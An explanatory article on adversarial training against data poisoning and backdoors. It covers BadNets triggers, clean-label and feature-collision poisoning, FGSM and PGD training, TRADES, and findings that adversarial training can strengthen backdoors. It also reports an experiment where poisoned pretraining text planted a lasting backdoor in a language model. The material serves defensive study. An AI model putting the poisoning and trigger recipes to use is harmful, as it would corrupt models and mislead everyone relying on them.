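# Adversarial training against backdoors and poisoned data: from random perturbations to gradient-based attacks

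## Backdoors, poisoned data and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input within a set limit to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered input with its original label. Researchers developed the method to defend against adversarial examples. To create one, an attacker changes an input, usually an image, too slightly for a person to notice but enough that an already trained model misclassifies it.

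In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data to change how the trained model behaves. One form plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have since tried adversarial training against poisoning too, mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

### A patch and a false label

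The simplest backdoor needs a few altered pixels and one target label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied some training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label of their choice and added them to the training set. The resulting network's error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an untampered network. When the bright pixel was present, the network gave the attackers' label more than 99.9% of the time.

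The recipe also worked on photographs of US traffic signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered network, so a user who ran the usual test on held-out clean pictures would find nothing wrong. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

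Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the patched image x̃ as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

The clean image x is a list of d pixel values (784 for a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels). The trigger t is a list of the same length that holds the pattern, and the mask m is 1 under the patch and 0 everywhere else. The 1 in the brackets is a list of d ones, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The trigger's values replace the image's under the patch, where 1 − m is zero, and the rest of the image stays the same because m is zero there. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers only 9 of the 784 values, but it can change each of them from black to white. Other triggers spread over the whole image, for instance as a faint overlay.

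### What the attacker changes

The *BadNets* attack is a form of dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered images carry false labels. These labels can reveal the attack. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) used a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples to score every image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. They then inspected by hand the images whose labels fitted worst. About 20 of the first 300 were poisoned, and the worst of these were plainly mislabelled.

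In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. Adding a patch alone works poorly because the model can fit the label "bird" from the bird itself, without using the patch. When Turner and colleagues tried it, the success rate passed 50% for only one class, even at a poisoning rate of 25%. They then perturbed the images before adding the patch, which made the bird hard for a model to classify without misleading a person, so the patch became easier to learn.

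Label poisoning changes the labels of training images but not the images themselves. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives label flipping as the typical case, in which the attacker switches chosen examples to wrong classes and so distorts the boundary the model learns between classes. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only labels, as in FLIP, a method the survey lists.

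A trigger works on many inputs, but the attacker must be able to add it to the input once the model is in use. Targeted poisoning does without that access. The attacker picks one test input in advance and tampers with the training data until the finished model gets that input wrong. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, explain a common technique, feature collision. Call the chosen test image x_t, and let x_b be an ordinary training image from the class into which the attacker wants x_t to fall. The attacker looks for the poisoned image x that minimises

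‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where f converts an image into the internal features of an already trained network. The part with f pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The part with β keeps the poison looking like x_b, so that its label still seems right. If enough poisons surround the target there, training assigns the whole region to the wrong class, and the target goes with it although nobody has altered the target itself.

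### Integrity, availability and the present threat

"Integrity" has two uses in this field. In the attack taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, it is a type of attacker's goal. An integrity attack, such as a backdoor or targeted poisoning, makes the model produce the errors the attacker wants. An availability attack lowers the model's overall performance until it is of little use. The simplest example is indiscriminate label flipping. Availability attacks are usually easier to notice because they reduce ordinary accuracy figures.

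"Integrity" can also refer to the data. NIST recommends "integrity attestation" for datasets, a safeguard against unnoticed tampering. In this sense all data poisoning violates integrity, including poisoning meant to damage availability. Research on adversarial training deals with both senses. Its backdoor experiments concern integrity attacks, while some of its work on perturbed or mislabelled training data concerns availability. In all of these cases the data have lost their integrity before training begins.

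According to NIST, poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Even so, there are documented cases involving systems that kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of hostile conversations on Twitter. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

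Large models give attackers more openings. Zhao and colleagues point out that these models' training sets are too big and too mixed for anyone to check every sample. Language models also pass through several training stages, and an attacker can poison each of them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, names crowdsourced and open-source instruction data as an entry point. Researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first stage, in an experiment that 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) reported in November. Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. For 92.7% of the triggered test prompts, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the attackers' command at least once in 32 attempts, though the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

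### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the change to the image. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output departs from the label. E is the average over the data. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε is the upper limit on that change. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become any value from 92 to 108. All the images within the budget form a ball of radius ε around x.

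The attacker solves the inner maximization problem by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss is small everywhere in the ball around an image, no attack within the budget can fool the model on that image. In practice, the training algorithm only searches for the worst change, with no guarantee of finding it.

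In each step of adversarial training, the algorithm draws a small batch of labelled images. Holding the parameters fixed, it calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the result within the ball of allowed perturbations. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters, as in ordinary training, to reduce the loss on the altered images with their original labels. It has to search again for the next batch because the model has changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the harmful ones. These repeated searches require a lot of computation, and NIST notes that the method also usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat.

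The perturbation type is the kind of change a training attack may make to an image. For example, the attack can change pixel values or shift pixels to new positions. When it shifts pixels, the budget ε limits the size of the shift.

### Why it might stop a backdoor, and why it might not

A backdoor trigger is a change to the input, so a model that still recognizes a stop sign under every perturbation the training algorithm can find should perhaps also recognize one with a sticker as the trigger. Gao and colleagues describe this as the general belief about adversarial training and backdoors.

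Adversarial training may not protect against a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the perturbation ball. On a 0–255 scale, a patch that turns a black pixel white changes its value by 255, about 32 times the 8 allowed by a budget of 8/255. Training with that budget covers small changes to every pixel at once, but gives no assurance against a change this large, even to only nine pixels.

Adversarial training also uses each label y as given, whether or not it is true. In a dirty-label poison y is false, so the outer minimisation pushes the model to give the false label to the patched image and to every image in the ball around it. A white patch is still nearly white after a shift of 8/255, so detecting the patch remains a reliable way to reduce the loss. Adversarial training can therefore make the response to the trigger more robust, along with everything else the model learns. In 2017, Gu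 and colleagues expected backdoors to persist even if adversarial inputs were solved, because neural networks are meant, in part, to recognise some property of an input and treat such inputs specially.

### Measuring a defence

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 of each, and the attacker's target label is 7. The model classifies 950 of the unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. A tester then perturbs every image within the budget to cause errors, and the model still classifies 450 correctly, so its adversarial accuracy is 45%. Finally, the tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show a seven. The model labels 810 of them "7", so the attack success rate is 90%, and the tester could not have detected this backdoor from the two accuracy figures alone.

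Leaving out the real sevens follows the definition in Turner and colleagues:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

where f is now the trained classifier and T the operation that adds the trigger. The condition after the bar matters. If the tester counted the sevens as well, a harmless model that recognised all of them would start from a "success rate" of 10%. Gao and colleagues word their definition more broadly, as the percentage of triggered samples that the model assigns to the target label, so small differences between papers can come from the counting.

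An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on clean data and has no trigger to test, so a defence is measured by how much of that accuracy it restores.

A low attack success rate also depends on which attacks were tested. Once a defence is public, attackers can study it and design attacks specifically to defeat it, known as adaptive attacks. Tests with older attacks are weak evidence of how the defence will perform against these. NIST reports that one group of researchers designed adaptive attacks for 13 published defences against adversarial examples and got past all of them. An attacker who knows the perturbation type and budget used in adversarial training can look for a trigger that those perturbations leave intact. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, a backdoor whose success rate adversarial training did not reduce.

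Adaptive attacks on training are harder to build than adaptive attacks on a finished model. Goldblum and colleagues describe poisoning as a two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses the poisons and the victim then trains on them, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of training. If the victim uses adversarial training, the training run itself contains a minimax problem, and the attacker can usually only approximate the solution. A failed adaptive attack may therefore mean that the defence is strong, or that the attacker's search was too weak to find poisons that would have worked.

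## Training attacks of increasing strength: random noise, one gradient step, many steps

Work on poisoned data takes its methods for choosing perturbations from earlier work on defending against adversarial examples. These methods differ in how much they use the loss gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly.

### The update rules

Random noise makes no use of the gradient. The training algorithm draws the change to each pixel value at random, either from the whole range between −ε and ε or simply as +ε or −ε:

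x′ = x + δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" reduces each of its entries to +1 or −1. The size of an entry does not matter because the budget limits each pixel value separately, so changing one pixel less would not let the attacker change another pixel more.

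PGD takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

The index t counts the steps. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original, Π sets it to the nearest allowed value. For example, suppose ε is 8 on the 0–255 scale and a pixel that started at 100 has reached 107. A step of 2 would take it to 109, so Π sets it to 108. In their main experiments, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point in the ball around the image.

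### Noise against gradient in a linear model

A linear model shows why the gradient matters so much. Such a model multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, and the sign of the total score decides the class. To lower the score as far as possible, an attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction, and the score falls by

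ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

If the signs are random, most of the pushes cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight is 0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The gradient-sign perturbation moves the score by 0.96, while random signs typically move it by 0.017, a ratio of √3,072, or about 55. An image with a score of 0.5 would drop to −0.46 under the gradient attack and change class. Random noise would have to move the score by almost 29 times the typical amount to change the class.

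For a given d, the ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. If a single weight dominated the score, random noise would do nearly as much damage as a gradient step. For images, many small weights usually contribute to the score, so the ratio can grow with the number of pixels.

Training on noise therefore rarely exposes the model to harmful changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM-altered digits. After FGSM training, the error was 17.9%. It was 86.2% after training with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by the full quarter, and 90.4% after training with random changes of any size up to a quarter.

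Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With a budget of 4/255, an undefended network correctly classified 39.0% of FGSM-altered photographs, compared with 36.6% and 36.0% for two networks trained on noise. These results concern attacks on test inputs. Researchers have had to make the comparison separately for poisoned training data.

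### Why a curved loss needs several steps

For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network's loss curves, so the gradient at the original image may predict the loss at the edge of the ball poorly.

Suppose that changing one pixel value by δ changes the loss by 6δ − δ², and that an attack can change the pixel by at most 8. At δ = 0 the slope is 6, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 8. This changes the loss by 48 − 64 = −16, which makes the image easier to classify. PGD with steps of 2 moves to δ = 2 and then to δ = 4, where the slope is negative, so it moves back to δ = 2. At both points the loss is 8 higher than at the start, close to the maximum increase of 9 at δ = 3.

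A real image has thousands of such dimensions, and PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places in the ball, but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that their searches could have missed isolated, much higher maxima.

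### The CIFAR-10 results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues then compared three ways of training on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The budget was 8/255, and PGD took seven steps of 2/255 during training. The table gives the accuracy of their wider network.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
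| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified almost every image correctly under FGSM, but PGD fooled it on every image. A researcher who tested it only with FGSM would have wrongly concluded that it was robust. PGD training made the network more robust to both attacks but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. In a network one-tenth as wide, clean accuracy fell by 13.3 points, and adversarial accuracy was 43.7%, slightly lower than in the wider network.

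The PGD result has held up. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark. The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues has an adversarial accuracy of 44.04% there, so years of work on stronger attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by less than two points.

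### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with FGSM on ImageNet classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. It was right on 76.6% of clean photographs and 88.7% of photographs that FGSM had altered with a budget of 8/255. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image altered using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack does not use that label.

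The effect vanished when training and testing used a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely, a method that does not require the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean photographs and 73.4% on altered ones. However, a stronger attack that took many steps towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in training that never used true labels, so leaked labels cannot fully explain it. According to the paper, training on one-step examples reshapes the loss around each image until the gradient no longer points to a harmful change. Over a range of small budgets, a step along the gradient even lowered the loss, as in the one-pixel example above.

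A larger budget makes the problem worse because the loss can curve more over the larger region. Mądry and colleagues noted that for a small budget ε the loss is often close to linear, and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), one-step training suffered from label leaking at budgets of 12/255 and 16/255, and the remedy for ImageNet was to take two steps of 8/255 each.

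### What each step costs, and catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept returning to FGSM because it needs little computation. Ordinary training runs each batch of images forwards and backwards through the network once to work out how to adjust the parameters. Adding random noise to the images takes almost no extra computation. Each gradient step of an attack adds another forward and backward pass, so FGSM training needs two passes per batch and seven-step PGD training needs eight.

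Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured the difference in training time on CIFAR-10 with a single consumer graphics card. An epoch, or one run through the training set, took 25.4 seconds with FGSM and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD, so each additional attack step added about 13 seconds. On larger datasets, the extra computation limits who can do this research. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines, three of them as backups, to bring PGD training to ImageNet.

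Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training can work if the attack starts from a random point in the ball instead of from the image. They tested every model with a 50-step PGD attack, restarted ten times, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
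| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two zeros are examples of catastrophic overfitting, a term introduced by Wong and colleagues. The network becomes more robust at first. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy against PGD drops to zero, even on the training images, while its accuracy against FGSM keeps rising. The collapse does not show up in clean accuracy, and the two collapsed networks in this table are among the most accurate on clean images.

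Wong and colleagues suspect that the training examples are too uniform. When FGSM starts from the image itself, nearly every pixel value changes by exactly +ε or −ε, and the network learns to resist only changes of that size. A step of 16/255 has the same result despite the random start, because it moves every pixel value to the limit or past it, and clipping brings any overshoot back to the limit. PGD attacks on the collapsed networks support this explanation, since they succeeded with changes that were more often between zero and the limit.

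A developer can easily detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and can then go back to the last version of the model from before the collapse. With FGSM started from the unperturbed image, the model recovered this way had an adversarial accuracy of 38.86%, but a clean accuracy of only 71.14%.

In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD was 4.6 points better than the best FGSM variant when both used the same techniques for fast training, although they describe FGSM with a random start as equally effective. Training took 69 minutes with PGD and 12 minutes with the FGSM variant.

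### Why clean accuracy falls

Adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy on small or easy problems, perhaps because it supplies extra examples of the kind the model gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84% by training with FGSM. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a benefit when they trained on few examples, but as they added data, the robust models became less accurate on clean data than the standard ones.

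To explain this, they constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of the weak features predicts it very well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class, so that the average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has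 95% accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every possible classifier on this dataset. If its clean error is at most e, then

adversarial accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% adversarial accuracy. The limit falls to 19% at 99% clean accuracy and to 1.9% at 99.9%.

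The proof compares attacked +1 inputs with clean −1 inputs. After the attack, their weak features have the same distribution, so only the strong feature can distinguish them. The strong feature is +1 for 95% of the attacked +1 inputs and for 5% of the clean −1 inputs, so any particular input is at most 19 times as common among the attacked +1 inputs as among the clean −1 inputs. If a classifier answers "+1" on a share e of the clean −1 inputs, it can therefore answer "+1" on at most 19e of the attacked +1 inputs. The same holds with the signs exchanged. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

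Photographs may not resemble this dataset. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the example lets the attacker change an input's true class. In some +1 inputs, the strong feature happens to be −1. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features as well, all the evidence favours −1, and an ideal classifier should give that answer. On this view, the altered input belongs to the other class and is not an adversarial example.

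*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that real images of different classes in the usual test sets are far enough apart that the balls around them do not overlap, so a classifier that is accurate and robust on all of them could exist. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and looks for the cause in current training methods. It acknowledges that a test set may lack the rare pairs of near-identical pictures with different labels. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfect classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but standard networks could still get part of their accuracy from fragile features and would lose that part in adversarial training.

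### TRADES: setting the exchange rate

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They split the adversarial error into two parts:

adversarial error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

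min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean image and f(x′) is its output for the perturbed one. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs, and the weight 1/λ sets the strength of this penalty. PGD training compares the output for the perturbed image with the label and has no separate term for clean images. In TRADES, the search for x′ has to start from x plus a little random noise, because the two outputs are identical at x′ = x and the gradient there is zero.

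Zhang and colleagues varied the weight 1/λ for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 91.3% and adversarial accuracy 26.5% at 1/λ = 0.1, compared with 87.0% and 44.7% at 1/λ = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 1/λ = 5. Raising 1/λ from 1 to 5 thus increased adversarial accuracy by about six points and reduced clean accuracy by about five. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights, probably because the task is easier.

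With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% adversarial accuracy. The clean error was 15.1%, and the boundary error, measured with PGD, was at least 28.3%.

### Raising the attack's strength gradually

Starting training with weak attacks and strengthening them later might also reduce the trade-off. One reason to try it is that when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD from the start, some of the networks learned only to give the same answer for every image.

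Early evidence for delaying the attacks was not encouraging. Kurakin and colleagues trained on only clean images for the first 10,000 to 40,000 of about 150,000 steps, then added one-step attacks. The delay changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points, and the longer delays reduced accuracy against large perturbations by up to 4 points. Varying the perturbation budget ε did help. Networks trained with one fixed ε resisted only that ε, so Kurakin and colleagues recommend drawing ε at random for each image.

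Later schedules did better. RobustBench includes two methods from 2020 that strengthen PGD during training, both tested on CIFAR-10 with the same network design as Mądry and colleagues' model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* reaches 86.84% clean accuracy and 50.72% adversarial accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the older model. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* reaches 84.52% and 53.51%, close to TRADES at 84.92% and 53.08%. These entries may differ in more than the schedule, so the schedule may not account for all of the gain over plain PGD training. Starting with weaker attacks seems to help modestly at best, and training still needs a strong attack by the end.

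### More data, larger models and the figures for 2026

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed, for a simple data model, that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm. If that is also true of photographs, part of the measured trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from a shortage of data. The consistency term of TRADES doesn't use labels, so unlabelled images are useful for training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a standard classifier to label extra images, then trains on these together with the original ones.

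Image generators have since made extra training data almost unlimited, with a large effect on accuracy. RobustBench has two CIFAR-10 entries for the method in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). The model trained without extra images has a clean accuracy of 85.31% and an adversarial accuracy of 57.09%. The model trained with 20 million synthetic images, which has a slightly shallower network, reaches 92.16% and 67.73%. Both accuracies rose, so the earlier models had not reached a fixed limit.

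In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy, using a very large network and 300 million synthetic images. It was 6.5 points better than the model of Mądry and colleagues on clean images and almost 30 points better under attack. The undefended model on the list had 94.78% clean and 0.0% adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best entry reached only 75.22% and 42.66%.

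Comparing the defences with a single undefended model, however, makes them look better than they are. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with standard models of the same design or, when none was available (about half the cases), a related design. At a budget of 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the average gap was 8.5 points. With exact matches only, the gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. These averages include many older models, but even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.9 points behind the best standard classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

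New methods continue to address the balance between clean and adversarial accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that both are higher than with PGD training on the same networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a 5-point gain in adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network, along with a modest loss on clean images, which it calls a common trade-off.

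## The 2020 finding that adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant

In an artificial dataset built by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes a model depend on features too strong for the attacker to reverse. Someone who can edit the training data can add such a feature. In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that a simple backdoor attack succeeded far more often on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

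### A sticker with a correct label

Weng and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with PGD. To poison the data, they put a small sticker in the bottom right corner of some images from the target class and left the labels correct. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they did not perturb the images to make the sticker easier to learn, because that could have interfered with adversarial training.

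On a scale from 0 to 1, the PGD budget was 0.3 with ten steps for MNIST and 8/255 with five steps for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
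| ImageNet | PGD | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 16.9 points and raised the backdoor's success rate from almost nothing to about two-thirds.

The poisoned images made up 5% of the training set. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so half of the target class had the sticker. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer called this unrealistic but noted that the effect persisted at lower poisoning rates. The reviewer also asked what 5% meant for ImageNet, where each class contains about 0.1% of the images.

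### Weaker and stronger training attacks

FGSM training increased the attack success rate less than PGD training did, to 44.7% on MNIST, 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.8% on ImageNet. It also reduced clean accuracy less, to 84.9% on CIFAR-10 and 65.2% on ImageNet. On MNIST, halving the PGD budget lowered the attack success rate from 67.2% to 37.7%.

Stronger adversarial training did not always raise the backdoor's success rate, however. Doubling the number of PGD steps on MNIST lowered the rate to 57.7%. On ImageNet, with ten steps, doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered it only from 72.1% to 70.2%. Weng and colleagues warn in their supplementary material against ranking the adversarially trained networks by these settings, since a larger budget or more steps may not make a network more robust. All of these networks were still more vulnerable to the backdoor than the normally trained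 ones.

They also tried interval bound propagation, a training method that can guarantee robustness to perturbations within a set budget. It calculates the range of values each neuron could take under any such perturbation, then trains the network on the worst case. On MNIST, it raised the attack success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor already worked 99.9% of the time after standard training, so they reduced the poisoning rate to 0.5%. At that rate, interval bound propagation raised the success rate from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

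One result doesn't fit a simple trade-off between robustness to backdoors and robustness to adversarial examples. Adding layers that filter noise out of the network's internal features, without adversarial training, raised the backdoor attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6%, but adversarial accuracy stayed at 0%.

### Smaller, rarer and fainter triggers

Weng and colleagues then changed the trigger and the amount of poison. Each cell of the table shows the attack success rate after standard training, followed by the rate after PGD training.

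| Change to the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sticker (1 pixel; 7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Poisoning rate of 1% | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Sticker in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero in the sticker's area | – | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

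Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate in every case. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 1% with adversarial training produced a more reliable backdoor than a rate of 5% with standard training. An attacker could therefore use fewer poisoned images, making them harder to find.

### Why a robust network learns the sticker

To look for a cause, Weng and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. The adversarially trained network relied more on shapes a person would recognise. They concluded that it relies more on robust features, which small perturbations can't destroy, and that the sticker is a robust feature that predicts the target label.

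On the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, a model has more to gain from learning a trigger in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In ordinary training, the weak features together are almost always right, so also learning a trigger adds almost nothing. Under attack, the model has only the strong feature, which is wrong 5% of the time. If half of the target class has a trigger too strong for the attacker to remove, a model that learns the trigger can classify all of those inputs correctly.

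Adversarial training also made the blue-channel trigger more effective, which seems to contradict this explanation because Weng and colleagues describe that trigger as a non-robust, pixel-level feature. But a trigger can be hard for a person to see and still be robust to the training attack. Setting a blue value of 150 to zero changes it by almost 19 times a perturbation budget of 8/255, so PGD can't undo the change. The effect may therefore depend on whether the trigger survives the perturbations used in training rather than on whether it looks like a meaningful shape.

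Later theory supports parts of this account. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for simplified data without a backdoor trigger, that standard training mainly learns non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied spurious features, which go along with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. An image's background is one example, and a trigger behaves much like one. For a linear model whose attacker may change every input value by up to ε, they show that adversarial training minimises

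c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖₁)²

Here σ is the model's typical prediction error on clean data, c₁ is about 0.80, c₂ is about 0.36, and ε‖θ‖₁ is the most the attacker can move the output, as in the linear model of the previous section. Suppose a genuine feature varies by 0.05. It needs a weight of 20 to move the output by 1, so an attack with ε = 0.03 can move the output by 0.6. A spurious feature that varies by 1 needs a weight of only 1, so the same attack can move the output by only 0.03.

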